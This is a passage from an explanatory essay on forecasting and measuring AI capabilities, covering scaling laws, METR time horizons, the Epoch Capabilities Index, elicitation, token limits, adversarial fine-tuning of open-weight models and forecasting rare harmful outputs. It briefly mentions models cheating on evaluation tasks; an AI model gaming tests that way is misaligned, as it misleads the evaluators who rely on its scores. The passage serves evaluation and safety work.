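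For a dangerous ability, a developer could fine-tune today's model on examples of the task and estimate how soon models will have the ability. This requires good examples, which may be hazardous to collect. Snell and colleagues also warn that fine-tuning may help less with agents, models that carry out long tasks using tools, because such tasks combine many skills. They don't know whether fine-tuning speeds up a change in the model or reveals an ability it already had. If the ability was already there, a small model may have it long before the forecast date, and someone with a few hundred examples could bring it out.

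### Predicting hard tests from easy ones

In *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024) collected the scores of 77 public models from 21 families on common benchmarks instead of training new models. They used principal component analysis to reduce these to a few combined scores. The first, roughly a measure of general ability, accounted for nearly 80% of the variation between models, and the first three together accounted for about 97%. Within each family, general ability rose by the same amount each time compute doubled, but some families gained more ability from the same compute than others.

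Ruan and colleagues then fitted S-shaped curves that relate the combined scores to harder tasks, including four that Wei and colleagues had listed as emergent. With dozens of models instead of four or five, the apparent jumps became smooth curves, though some were very steep. By their formulas, going from 10% to 90% accuracy takes about 160 times the compute for unscrambling words, but only about six times for subtracting three-digit numbers. Compute here means what a Llama 2 model would need to reach the same ability. A developer who increases compute tenfold with each new model could see the subtraction score go from poor to excellent in one step, even though the curve is smooth.

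They fitted the curves to 47 weaker models and tested them on 30 stronger ones. They published their formulas in May 2024 and checked them that September against 20 newer models, including a Meta model with 405 billion parameters. The formulas predicted performance on the emergent tasks well. Their predictions for school mathematics without step-by-step reasoning were somewhat off but followed the general trend.

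These forecasts use a new model's scores on easier tests, so someone must first train the model or forecast those scores separately. The method is mainly useful for estimating the result of an expensive test from several cheap ones. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* describes a related approach by Zhang and colleagues (2024), who looked for easier tasks whose results correlate strongly with later abilities.

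### Which forecasts came before the result?

A researcher who already knows a larger model's result can unintentionally choose a curve or cut-off that fits it. A forecast recorded before the result is known is therefore much stronger evidence than a curve fitted afterwards.

| Forecast | Distance | Outcome | Made before the result was known? |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4's loss (OpenAI) | 10,000 times the compute | Very close | Yes, shortly after training began |
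| GPT-4 on HumanEval (OpenAI) | 1,000 times the compute | Close for five of six groups of problems | Yes, registered before training ended |
| 2.4-billion-parameter model on HumanEval (Hu and colleagues) | About 2.6 times the compute | Off by 0.05% to 21% | Yes, by their account, before training began |
| Emergent tasks in 20 new models (Ruan and colleagues) | Up to four months | Mostly close | Yes, but using the new models' scores on other tests |
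| Largest Llama 3 model (*The Llama 3 Herd of Models*) | Four orders of magnitude of compute | Slightly too low | Meta published the forecast and result together |
| Four tests with OpenLLaMA (Snell and colleagues) | 1.9 to 4.3 times the compute | Within 0.1 of the true loss | No, the larger models already existed |
| Llama 2 on APPS (Snell and colleagues) | From 70 to about 325 billion parameters | Not checked | Yes |

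OpenAI's forecasts extrapolated much further than the others made in advance, but they covered only loss and performance on problems that smaller models could sometimes solve. Snell's team forecast abilities that the smaller models lacked, but there is no result to compare with the only forecast they made in advance.

### Wrong answers that compete with the right one

Loss is usually easier to predict than a score on a multiple-choice test, even though both come from the same probabilities. Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024), in *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?*, traced the difficulty through each step of calculating the score, using five model families and twelve benchmarks.

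The calculation starts with the logarithm of the probability that a model gives to the correct option, out of everything it could have written. Converting this logarithm into a probability changes nothing important. The software then divides that probability by the total probability of all the listed options, and marks the answer right if the correct option has the largest share.

At each step, the researchers measured how closely the result for each question correlated with training compute. On ARC Challenge, a set of science questions, about 90% of questions had a correlation above 0.75 at the start, but only about 40% did once the calculation included the wrong options. Marking answers right or wrong weakened the correlation further. Using the Brier score instead avoided some of this further weakening, but it couldn't recover the correlation lost by including the wrong options.

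As with the four invented models in the opening section, whether a model gets a question right also depends on the probabilities it gives the wrong options. A model that gives the right option 40% gets the question right if it spreads the other 60% evenly over three wrong options, but not if it puts it all on one. A tempting wrong option can even make a larger model fail a question that a smaller one got right. Suppose a small model gives the right option 1% and the most likely wrong option 0.5%, with the rest going to words that aren't among the options. A larger model, which has learned what a plausible answer looks like, gives the same two options 10% and 15%. The probability of the right option has risen tenfold, but the larger model gets the question wrong.

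Schaeffer and colleagues found that the probabilities of right and wrong options tend to rise together as compute grows, which suggests a forecaster could fit a separate curve to every wrong option of every question. But for a given probability of the right option, the probability of the wrong ones varied by several orders of magnitude, so they left open whether such forecasts would be accurate enough.

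They also argue that averaging over many questions doesn't remove the problem. Moving probability from one wrong option to another can change the score on one question but not on another, so there is no reason for the effects to cancel. Averaging can still help. Gadre and colleagues (2024), whom they cite, found clearer trends after combining dozens of benchmarks than on individual tasks.

Programming tests have no list of wrong options, which may partly explain why OpenAI and Hu's team could predict HumanEval results so well.

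### How often the trends hold

*Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) re-examined the 46 tasks that Gadre and colleagues had studied. On 18 of them (39%), scores improved as loss fell, in a way that a simple formula could describe. On the other 28, scores got worse, changed direction, jumped, varied erratically or showed no trend.

The results also depended on choices that might seem harmless, such as which text was used to measure loss. To compare models trained on different collections of text, researchers have to measure loss on the same text for all of them. When Lourie and colleagues used ordinary web pages, models trained on two different collections followed the same curve on HellaSwag, a common-sense test. When they used computer code, one collection looked much better. On a test of answering questions in conversation, changing this text reversed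 which collection looked better.

They also compared ten tasks that appeared in two separate studies, and the results differed for three of them. Scores on CommonsenseQA improved cleanly in one study and changed direction in the other, where the questions had fewer answer choices. BoolQ, a test of yes-or-no questions, showed no trend in one study because its models' losses were too similar. A trend appeared with a wider range of models.

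The BoolQ result suggests that the share of capabilities that can be predicted may be higher than 39%. Some tasks may look unpredictable only because researchers tested too few kinds of model. The figure also depends on the formula used, since some of the tasks that jumped may follow an S-shaped curve. Lourie and colleagues limit their conclusion to current practice and think better techniques may overcome some of the difficulties. Their evidence still shows that forecasters should check that a trend holds for each task, with the same training data and form of test, before relying on it.

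*Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining* (2026) reports a tidier result, in which models of every size and training strategy fell on a single curve of performance against loss. Averaging accuracy over five tests made this easier. So did the way the researchers handled tests on which smaller models score close to zero, including HumanEval. For these, they measured how well a model predicts the correct answer instead of whether it produces it. That measure changes smoothly as models improve, but it doesn't show how often a model will produce the correct answer.

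There is also good evidence that the link between loss and capability is stable when the training data stay the same. *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026), an overview of research with small models, describes work in which loss corresponded to capability even when the models differed in size, design and way of dividing text into tokens. *LLMs on the Line* (2025) similarly found that loss on a test follows loss on training text along a regular curve, even for tests on which the models never achieve high accuracy. The Basque experiments of Elhady and colleagues showed that the link can change when the training data change.

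Performance trends in smaller models may not continue in very large ones. According to *Unveiling Downstream Performance Scaling of LLMs* (2025), these trends often change unexpectedly in models with around 70 billion parameters, either because new abilities appear or because scores approach their maximum.

### Forecasting what happens after pretraining

Most of these methods base their forecasts on pretraining, which was reasonable for GPT-4. OpenAI tested GPT-4 on the exams' multiple-choice questions before and after reinforcement learning from human feedback, which rewards answers that people prefer. The two versions scored about the same on average, so a forecast that ignored this later training would have lost little accuracy.

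It is no longer safe to assume that pretraining loss predicts a model's task scores. A curve that converts pretraining loss into a score would have given the same forecast for GPT-4o and the much more capable o3. Extra training stages also make small experiments harder to extrapolate. *Small-Scale Experiments* points out that forecasting task scores involves the same difficulties as forecasting loss, multiplied across several stages of training and many tests.

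Models can also do better when they use more computing time to answer a question. Ruan and colleagues tested two simple ways of doing this on school mathematics: having the model reason step by step, and having it do so five times and taking the most common answer. Using models trained with no more compute than the smallest Llama 2, they predicted fairly accurately how much each method would help stronger models. As models improved, the benefit of step-by-step reasoning grew more than the benefit of taking several answers. They did not test heavier use of computing time, which they named, along with fine-tuning, as a subject for further work.

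They also had some success predicting the performance of agents. On two collections of agent tasks, they withheld the top tenth of models, including GPT-4, and predicted their scores from weaker models' results on ordinary benchmarks. The predictions were close, and they relied heavily on programming ability. When the team withheld a fifth of the models on one of the collections, the predictions were somewhat too low. All these models were already public, and their agents were simple and performed far worse than people on realistic tasks.

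To forecast a modern agent's capabilities from small models, a developer would have to predict the results of pretraining, the gains from reinforcement learning, and the effect of tools and computing time. Forecasts based on trends over calendar time don't require these separate estimates, because the scores of released models already reflect whatever their developers did after pretraining.

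## Have trends in AI progress held, and what did they miss?

Averaged over many tasks, AI progress has followed fairly regular trends since 2019. People who extended those trends got the direction right but usually predicted too little progress. The trends also gave little indication of which abilities would come next, and they did not predict 2026's sharp fall in pretraining loss or its rush of mathematical proofs.

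### Task length as a measure of ability

METR, a non-profit organisation that tests AI systems, measures ability by how long tasks take a skilled person. A model's 50% time horizon is the length of task that it completes half the time. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the procedure:

1. Collect over a hundred tasks that software can mark automatically, mainly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity.
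2. Pay skilled people to attempt them, and take the geometric mean of the successful times as each task's length. (This gives unusually slow attempts less weight than an ordinary average would.)
3. Give the model tools and have it attempt every task six times. Staff then check for runs in which it cheated.
4. Fit a curve that relates the model's success rate to task length, and find where the curve crosses 50%.

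The curve has the form

success rate = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^β)

where t is the time a person needs, h is the 50% time horizon, and β sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. Suppose that h is two hours and β is 1. The model then completes 80% of half-hour tasks, 50% of two-hour tasks and 20% of eight-hour tasks. Its 80% time horizon is therefore half an hour.

A two-hour horizon refers to tasks that take people two hours. AI agents are usually several times faster on the tasks they complete. The people METR timed had no background knowledge of the task, so they were more like new hires than experienced staff, and a two-hour horizon doesn't mean the model can do everything an employee does in two hours.

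METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) found that the time a person needs to complete a task strongly predicts whether a model will succeed at it. Models' time horizon, measured by how long tasks take a person, grew from about two seconds for GPT-2, released in 2019, to about 50 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025. That is a 1,500-fold increase in six years, or one doubling roughly every seven months. An exponential curve fit the results much better than a straight line.

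Progress then sped up. In January 2026 METR revised its task set and estimated that AI time horizons had doubled every 4.3 months since 2023. According to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, Claude Opus 4.6 reached a time horizon of about 12 hours in February 2026. An early version of Claude Mythos Preview, which METR added in May, reached at least 16 hours.

Extrapolating from Claude 3.7 Sonnet with a seven-month doubling time would have given a horizon of about 2.6 hours for February 2026, less than a quarter of the actual figure. The same method would have put a 12-hour horizon in about May 2027, some 15 months too late. The change of task set may explain part of the gap, but the faster doubling time explains much of it.

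### A shortage of hard tasks

METR can't say how far above 16 hours the Mythos horizon was, because it considers measurements beyond that length unreliable. METR (2026) reported in February that most of the tasks behind the original trend took people eight hours or less. Even after the January revision, METR (2026) had relatively few tasks that the newest models failed. When a model completes nearly every task, the estimate depends on a handful of failures and the statistical settings. METR first put Claude Opus 4.6 at about 14.5 hours, then lowered the figure after finding a mistake in one of those settings. With a doubling time of 4.3 months, though, that error equals little more than a month of progress.

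The kind of task matters more than the statistics. METR found similar exponential trends in other fields, but at very different levels, and it expects horizons across all economically valuable work to differ by several orders of magnitude. Its tasks are also tidier than most jobs. In one study summarised in METR's *Notes*, the software's maintainers would have rejected about half of the code changes that had passed the automatic tests of SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software faults.

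METR's update of November 2026 added much longer and more open-ended tasks. The full title of *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". Some abilities kept improving exponentially, but models did worse on tasks that call for judgment. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of the evaluations useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. A trend measured on tasks that software can score may therefore overstate progress on other work.

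### One scale for many benchmarks

Most benchmarks are useful for only a few years, because early models score near zero and later ones near the maximum. The research group Epoch AI therefore combines results from many benchmarks into one score for each model, called the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI).

The method comes from school examinations, where it lets examiners compare pupils who sat different papers. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) gives the formula for a similar index of mathematical ability:

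chance of a correct answer = 1 / (1 + e^(−a × (θ − b)))

Here θ is the model's ability, b is the difficulty of the question, and a is how sharply the question separates strong models from weak ones. Software finds the values that best fit all the results together. The figures below are for two invented benchmarks with difficulties of 130 and 150 and an a of 0.2.

| Model's ability | Score on the older benchmark | Score on the newer benchmark |
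|---|---|---|
| 130 | 50% | 2% |
| 140 | 88% | 12% |
| 150 | 98% | 50% |
| 160 | 99.8% | 88% |

The two strongest models get nearly the same score on the older benchmark, as do the two weakest on the newer one. The models in the middle get informative scores on both, so the software can place the benchmarks on one scale.

The size of a point on Epoch AI's capability scale is arbitrary. Epoch set it by giving Claude 3.5 Sonnet a score of 130 and GPT-5 a score of 150, so a score of 160 doesn't mean a model is 7% more capable than one that scores 150. A different formula could also make the same progress look like a curve instead of a straight line.

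Epoch AI calculated that the best score on this scale rose by about 6 points a year before reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer, and by about 14 points a year from September 2024, when OpenAI released the first of them. The scores of the 13 record-setting models from then until June 2026 all lie within about two points of a straight line. But someone who extended the earlier, slower trend to June 2026 would have predicted a best score of about 144, and Claude Fable 5 scored 162.

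It is hard to say exactly when the trend changed. An earlier analysis by Epoch AI dated the acceleration to April 2024, five months before the first reasoning models came out, and found a smaller acceleration in METR's time horizons that October. In its April 2026 study, Epoch AI fitted eight kinds of curve to the early data on each of four measures and checked how well they predicted the later data. Separate straight lines for reasoning and other models did best on three of the measures, including the ECI and the time horizon. Several accelerating curves did nearly as well, so the data couldn't show how fast progress would be in later years. The fourth measure, based on unusual machine-learning problems with only five attempts and no outside tools, showed no acceleration. The other three consist largely of programming and mathematics, where software can check answers and reinforcement learning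 works best.

### Why averages rise smoothly

Sudden gains on single tasks can produce a smooth average, as with multiple-choice questions that cross the threshold at different model sizes. Suppose that a test has 200 tasks, and that models learn each one completely in a single month, chosen at random from a 40-month period. They learn about five tasks in a typical month, give or take two, and about 60 in a year, give or take six or seven. The yearly total is fairly predictable, although nobody knows which tasks will be next.

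METR estimated GPT-5's time horizon at about two hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Its overall success rate of about 50% is therefore a poor guide to whether it will succeed on a particular task.

The calculation assumes that models learn the tasks independently. Suppose instead that the 200 tasks fall into ten groups of 20, and that a single new method lets models learn a whole group at once. The expected number in a year is still 60, but the typical deviation rises from six or seven tasks to about 29. Reasoning seems to have been such a method, since it improved results on many benchmarks within months.

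The record across all companies can also be smoother than any one company's progress. *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024), a page of short posts still active in late 2026, separates the ECI by company. OpenAI's models began improving faster in 2024 and took the lead, while Anthropic's kept to their old pace until late 2025, when their rate of improvement also roughly doubled. The overall record shows only the first of these changes clearly, so a regulator who followed it would have had little warning that a particular company was about to start improving twice as fast.

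### A sudden fall in loss

Pretraining loss, which was supposed to be the most regular measure of AI progress, began falling faster for OpenAI's models in 2026. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) analyses the losses that OpenAI published for 13 of its models. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026, and by about 0.156 a year (seven times as fast) after that.

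More compute can't easily explain the change. Under the scaling law of Kaplan and colleagues, the fall in loss depends on the factor by which compute grows. For loss to fall seven times as fast, that factor must be raised to the seventh power. A company that had been quadrupling its training compute every year would have to start increasing it about 16,000-fold every year.

gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, proposes an undramatic explanation. OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for about two years. It then solved the problem, applied two years of accumulated research and made use of the larger computers it had acquired in the meantime. The data fit this quite well, because, as Mowshowitz points out, there was little difference in loss between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart. If OpenAI was catching up, the steep decline should end once it has done so.

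The alternative is that AI has begun to speed up AI research. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, reports METR's estimate that capabilities at Anthropic are advancing about twice as fast as before (range 1.3 to 3 times), and that AI assistance probably accounts for most of the increase. But outsiders can't check this properly. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, and much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations. nostalgebraist suspects instead that Anthropic got its gains from reasoning models a year later than OpenAI did.

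Toby Ord, a philosopher who writes on AI risk, worries that the shape of OpenAI's curve is an artefact of how the loss was measured, and OpenAI acknowledges that it used a small amount of text. Mowshowitz thinks an artefact is possible but unlikely.

Loss and the ECI have diverged. Between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, the loss barely changed while the ECI rose from 126 to 153, so a forecaster who followed only loss would have missed most of the progress from 2023 to 2025. When the loss began to fall quickly in 2026, the ECI's trend did not change comparably, so following only the ECI would have meant missing the change in pretraining. METR researchers have suggested that models differ in how well they use extra output tokens, which would affect their test results but not their loss. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) notes that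 this is only a hypothesis.

### Famous proofs and routine code

Mathematics is the most striking case of an ability that the general trends didn't predict. *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (2026), by LessWrong contributor djbinder, ranked open problems by how often papers mention them. Of the top 100, 32 had been resolved in the previous six months, in a wave of AI results. That is 16 times the previous record rate of four in a year. By comparison, the ECI trend rises by only seven points in a typical six months.

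One possible reason is that an incomplete proof doesn't count as a solution, so if many famous problems require about the same level of ability, models will solve most of them soon after reaching it. The number solved also depends on effort, because models can't solve problems that nobody gives them. Whatever the reason, a forecaster who had known the 2026 ECI scores in advance could not have used them to predict how many problems models would solve.

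Models have also been surprisingly poor at some seemingly ordinary work. In *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026), OpenAI estimated that in October its agents completed 46% of the research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. The success rate was 79% for monitoring training runs but only 25% for writing code that serves models to users. The 46% figure implies a 50% time horizon of a little under three hours on OpenAI's own work, whereas METR had measured at least 16 hours for a rival's model that spring. The models and tasks differ, so the two horizons aren't directly comparable, but the gap does show that a horizon measured on one set of tasks is a poor guide to the horizon on another.

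### How dated forecasts have fared

In August 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a machine-learning researcher at Berkeley, ran a contest in which forecasters predicted the best AI scores for the end of June 2022. His follow-up, *AI Forecasting: One Year In* (2022), reports that progress was much faster than the forecasters expected on MATH, a benchmark of competition maths problems, and on MMLU. Progress was slower than they expected on recognising images altered to fool the model.

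In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute asked how likely AI was to win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. AI experts put the probability at 8.6% on average, and superforecasters, who have strong forecasting records on other subjects, put it at 2.3%. Systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached the gold-medal standard in July 2025.

Epoch AI's trend line offers a more recent test of simple extrapolation. Extending the line from data of 1 September 2026 gave a score of about 168 for early November, with a 90% range of roughly 164 to 174. GPT-6 Astra scored 169, well within the range. Claude Fable 5.2, released on 9 November, scored 174, at the top of it. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, call this "just one data point". Epoch AI had also changed its scoring method since September, but that moved stronger models' scores by only about a point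 on average.

| Forecast | Predicted | Outcome | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH, June 2022 (Steinhardt's contest) | 12.7% | 50.3% | 38 points too low |
| MMLU, June 2022 (Steinhardt's contest) | 57.1% | 67.5% | 10 points too low |
| Olympiad gold by 2025 (Forecasting Research Institute) | 8.6% chance from experts, 2.3% from superforecasters | Happened | Much too doubtful |
| Time horizon, February 2026 (seven-month doubling) | 2.6 hours | About 12 hours | Too low by a factor of 4 to 5 |
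| Best ECI score, early November 2026 (Epoch AI) | 168 | 174 | 6 points too low, or about five months late |

The time-horizon forecast was calculated from METR's published trend after the result was known, while the others were made beforehand. All five forecasts underestimated progress, as did Tao's prediction about FrontierMath. These examples are too few and too haphazardly collected to prove a general bias, since people remember the forecasts that failed badly, but I still expect the next error to be an underestimate.

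Some forecasts are also hard to check. Metavert extends METR's trend to week-long tasks by late 2026. A working week is about 40 hours, but METR's spring task set could reliably measure only up to 16 hours, so it could not have shown whether the forecast came true.

### What a trend can support

Epoch AI's September trend line puts the best score in July 2027 at about 177. Adding 14 points a year to Claude Fable 5.2's score gives about 183. Either is a reasonable estimate of the general level, and they differ by about five months of progress. Epoch AI's error range is of similar size, but it assumes that the trend continues. When the slope changed in 2024, the error reached 18 points in under two years, so anyone planning further ahead needs to allow for another change.

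We cannot tell from either number what a model with that score will be able to do. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work. None of the models, including the two at the top of Epoch AI's index, met the standard the organisation expects of its employees. A developer can use the trend to decide how soon its next model will need fresh tests and stronger safeguards, but it must test directly whether that model can do a particular job or cause a particular kind of harm.

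## Can the capabilities of a finished model be measured?

Testers can often show that a finished model has a capability, but can rarely show that it lacks one. Many weaknesses of today's tests come from small budgets and careless design, and better methods can fix them. But a model that fails even the best test may still succeed with a prompt, a tool or a partner that the testers didn't try.

### Why a failure proves less than a success

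*Measuring What AI Systems Might Do* (Voudouris, Thalmann and colleagues, 2026) treats capabilities as dispositions, which differ from performance on any one occasion. Sugar, for example, is soluble even when it is dry. People can test its solubility because they know the conditions under which it dissolves, such as being put in water. Nobody has a similar list of conditions for testing whether a language model can plan a fraud.

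One genuine success is enough to show that a model can do something. To prove that it can't, testers would have to show that every combination of prompt, tools and computing time fails. A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 10⁹⁴ prompts of just 20 tokens, so they can try almost none of them. Testers can still be confident that a model lacks a capability when it is far too weak. For example, a model that can't write a working ten-line program won't break into a bank's computer systems, whatever the prompt. It is harder to be sure when a model fails narrowly, or fails for reasons that have little to do with the skill.

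Successes need checking too. The newsletter AI as Normal Technology examined Google's account of how its AI agents built an operating system. The account doesn't make clear how many attempts this took or whether people stepped in to help, and it reports no check on whether the agents copied code from the many student operating systems available online. Even if the system works perfectly, it may be weak evidence that agents can write one from scratch.

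### What better elicitation adds

In 2023 researchers put a size on what developers can gain without training a new model. Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, collected published results on prompting, tools and extra training, and converted each gain into a common unit:

compute-equivalent gain = C′ / C

Here C is the compute used to train the model, and C′ is the compute that a model without the enhancement would have needed to do equally well. For example, Toolformer, a model with 6.7 billion parameters trained to use a calculator, a search engine and other tools, beat GPT-3 on several benchmarks. GPT-3 was trained with about 20 times as much compute, so the gain on those benchmarks was at least 20.

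| Enhancement | Compute-equivalent gain | One-off cost, as a share of training compute | Cost of each use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tools (Toolformer) | Over 20 on facts, maths and dates | About 0.1% | Unchanged |
| A few solved examples in the prompt | Over 26 on one language benchmark | None | 5 to 50 times higher |
| Step-by-step reasoning | Over 9 on many benchmarks | None | 10 times higher |
| Rating 100 candidate answers and submitting the best | Over 26 on one maths benchmark | About 0.05% | 200 times higher |

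Most of the enhancements that Davidson and colleagues surveyed improved performance by more than a fivefold increase in training compute would. They ran no experiments of their own and don't put much confidence in any single figure. The gains are also limited to particular tasks. A calculator, for example, doesn't help with history, whereas extra training compute tends to help with nearly everything.

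Later results are of similar size. Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* compares GPT-4o with o1, an early reasoning model, and estimates that the gain on three science and mathematics benchmarks is equivalent to using roughly ten times the compute.

Much of the recent work concerns scaffolds, the programs that give a model its tools and decide which prompts it receives and when. *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (Starace, 2026) cites a comparison by Pimpale and colleagues in which Claude 3.5 Sonnet fixed 33% of the bugs in SWE-bench Verified with weak elicitation and 62.2% with strong elicitation. Starace ran five newer models with three scaffolds each on GAIA, a benchmark of everyday research tasks. On the harder questions, Claude Opus 4.7's accuracy differed by 28 percentage points between its best and worst scaffolds. That figure excludes runs spoiled by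 a software fault; counting them as failures reduces the gap to 14 points. The simplest scaffold also had different tools from the other two, which may explain part of the gap.

The results didn't support Starace's prediction that the strongest models would depend least on their scaffolds. On the harder questions, Opus 4.7, the strongest of the three Anthropic models, gained the most from elaborate scaffolds, while GPT-5.5's accuracy varied by only 6 points. Testers therefore can't assume that scaffolds will matter less as models improve, or that a scaffold that suits one company's model will get the best performance from another's.

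A scaffold can also transfer ability from one model to another. In *AI4AI at Test-Time* (2026), stronger models wrote scaffolds for GPT-5.4-mini, which averaged 48.8% on four benchmarks without one. With the best of these scaffolds, GPT-5.4-mini beat the full-size GPT-5.4, which had no scaffold, on all four. Some of the reasoning came from the model that wrote the scaffold, so it is unclear how much of the ability belongs to GPT-5.4-mini. This matters little for misuse, because anyone who has the scaffold can run GPT-5.4-mini with it cheaply.

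### The cost of stopping too soon

Testers also limit how many tokens a model may use on a task, and a model that runs out gets the same zero as one that cannot do the task. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), mainly from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests frontier models, raised the limits on several benchmarks. The table gives the average gain across six models.

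| Benchmark | Usual limit (tokens) | Raised limit (tokens) | Average gain (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions in many subjects) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| FrontierMath | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| TerminalBench (computer tasks by typed command) | Up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software faults) | Up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
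| HealthBench (medical conversations) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

The FrontierMath figure is uncertain because the team used only 12 of the benchmark's problems, so the average gain is between one and two problems per model. Gains on the two programming benchmarks were small partly because their token limits were already high. But HealthBench scores barely moved when the limit rose about 600-fold, so extra tokens don't help with every task.

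McFadyen and colleagues let models submit many answers and counted a task as solved if any answer was right. On Humanity's Last Exam, this raised scores by 25 points when models received feedback on whether each answer was correct, and by 9 points when they didn't. This scoring overstates how useful a model is to someone who can't tell a right answer from a wrong one, but it suits tests of hacking, because an attacker can see whether a break-in worked.

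AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports that raising the token limit from 2.5 million to 50 million lengthened the best models' 80% time horizon on hacking tasks from about 2 hours to about 14. Longer tasks need more tokens, so a fixed limit cuts off the longest ones first. The trend across models released over the previous year was about 60% steeper at the higher limit, so the measured speed of progress also depends on how many tokens the testers allow.

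Higher token limits are often affordable. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* reports that a run with a limit of 50 million tokens cost about $10 on average and never more than $60. About 8% of the tasks were solved only when the limit rose from 10 million to 50 million. A full evaluation costs far more because it repeats many tasks several times, but a criminal interested in one target doesn't need a full evaluation.

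Published research tends to understate ability further by testing old models. *Frontier Lag* (Gringras and Salahshoor, 2026) examined 12,668 papers and found that the typical one tested models 10.45 ECI points below the best then available, or about nine months of progress at the recent rate of 14 points a year. However, most of the test dates had to be estimated, and the gap was only 3.5 points among the 746 papers that gave a date. Reporting was also poor, with only about a fifth of the full-text papers on reasoning models stating whether reasoning was switched on.

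### Trying to make a model dangerous

A claim that a model lacks a capability is more convincing if people have tried hard to prove it wrong. Before OpenAI released gpt-oss, a model that anyone can download and modify, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, used reinforcement learning to make copies of it as capable as possible at biological threats and hacking, with web browsing for the biology tasks. These copies still did worse than OpenAI's o3, which the company had rated below its "High" level of danger in both fields. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that the company's safety advisers accepted this as evidence that an attacker could not bring the model up to that level.

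This is much better evidence than a failed test of the unmodified model, because few attackers have OpenAI's skill or equipment. But it covers only the training methods of August 2025. People who downloaded the model can keep it and apply later methods, including scaffolds written by much stronger models.

### No failures in a thousand trials

Testers also want to know how often a model will do something harmful that it is able to do, such as give a usable recipe for a poison. Suppose they make 1,000 independent trials and see no failures. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of this result is (1 − p)¹⁰⁰⁰. The highest rate compatible with it at 95% confidence is the one that makes this chance 5%:

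(1 − p)¹⁰⁰⁰ = 0.05, so p ≈ 0.003

The true failure rate could therefore be as high as about 0.3%, or 3,000 failures in a million uses. After n trials without a failure, this upper limit is roughly 3 / n.

| Trials without a failure | Highest compatible failure rate | Failures in a million uses at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3% | 30,000 |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 3,000 |
| 10,000 | 0.03% | 300 |
| 3,000,000 | 0.0001% | 1 |

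These are upper limits, and the true rate may be far lower. But the calculation assumes that the trials resemble real use. If a thousand questions all came from polite chemistry students, testers would learn little about how the model responds to someone determined to get the recipe.

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, found a way to learn more from a small test. A query that produces no harmful answer when someone tries it once may still have a small chance of producing one, and that chance varies greatly between queries. Their method estimates the danger from the riskiest queries:

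1. For each test query, estimate the probability p of a harmful answer, either by asking many times or from the probabilities that the model assigns to tokens.
2. Convert each p into a score, ψ = −log(−log p), which rises as p rises.
3. Take the ten highest scores and fit a straight line, log(1/n) = aψ + b, where 1/n is the share of queries that score at least ψ, and a and b are constants.
4. Extend the line to the number of queries that the model will receive in use.

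Suppose the riskiest of 100 queries has a 1 in 1,000,000 chance of producing a harmful answer, and the riskiest of 1,000 has a 1 in 10,000 chance. The base-10 logarithm of the probability has shrunk in magnitude by a third, from −6 to −4, and the method assumes that it will shrink by a third again with each further tenfold increase in the number of queries.

| Size of the group of queries | Chance of a harmful answer from the riskiest | Basis |
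|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 in 1,000,000 | Test |
| 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 | Test |
| 10,000 | About 1 in 460 | Forecast |
| 100,000 | About 1 in 60 | Forecast |

An ordinary test that put each of the thousand queries to the model once would almost certainly have found nothing.

Jones and colleagues tried this on Claude models, using queries about dangerous chemicals and biological substances. From tests of 100 to 1,000 queries, they forecast how risky the worst of up to 90,000 queries would be. The forecasts came within a factor of ten of the true risk 72% of the time. The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude (a factor of about 50), so some misses must have been very large. About a third of the forecasts were too low, compared with 72% for a simpler method.

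Most of these experiments counted a particular sentence or keyword as a "harmful answer", which is easier to measure than whether a model's instructions work. The method also requires test queries drawn from the same source as later queries, but real attackers change their approach when it fails. The method therefore makes small tests much more informative about the kinds of query the testers have thought of.

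### Does the test measure what its name suggests?

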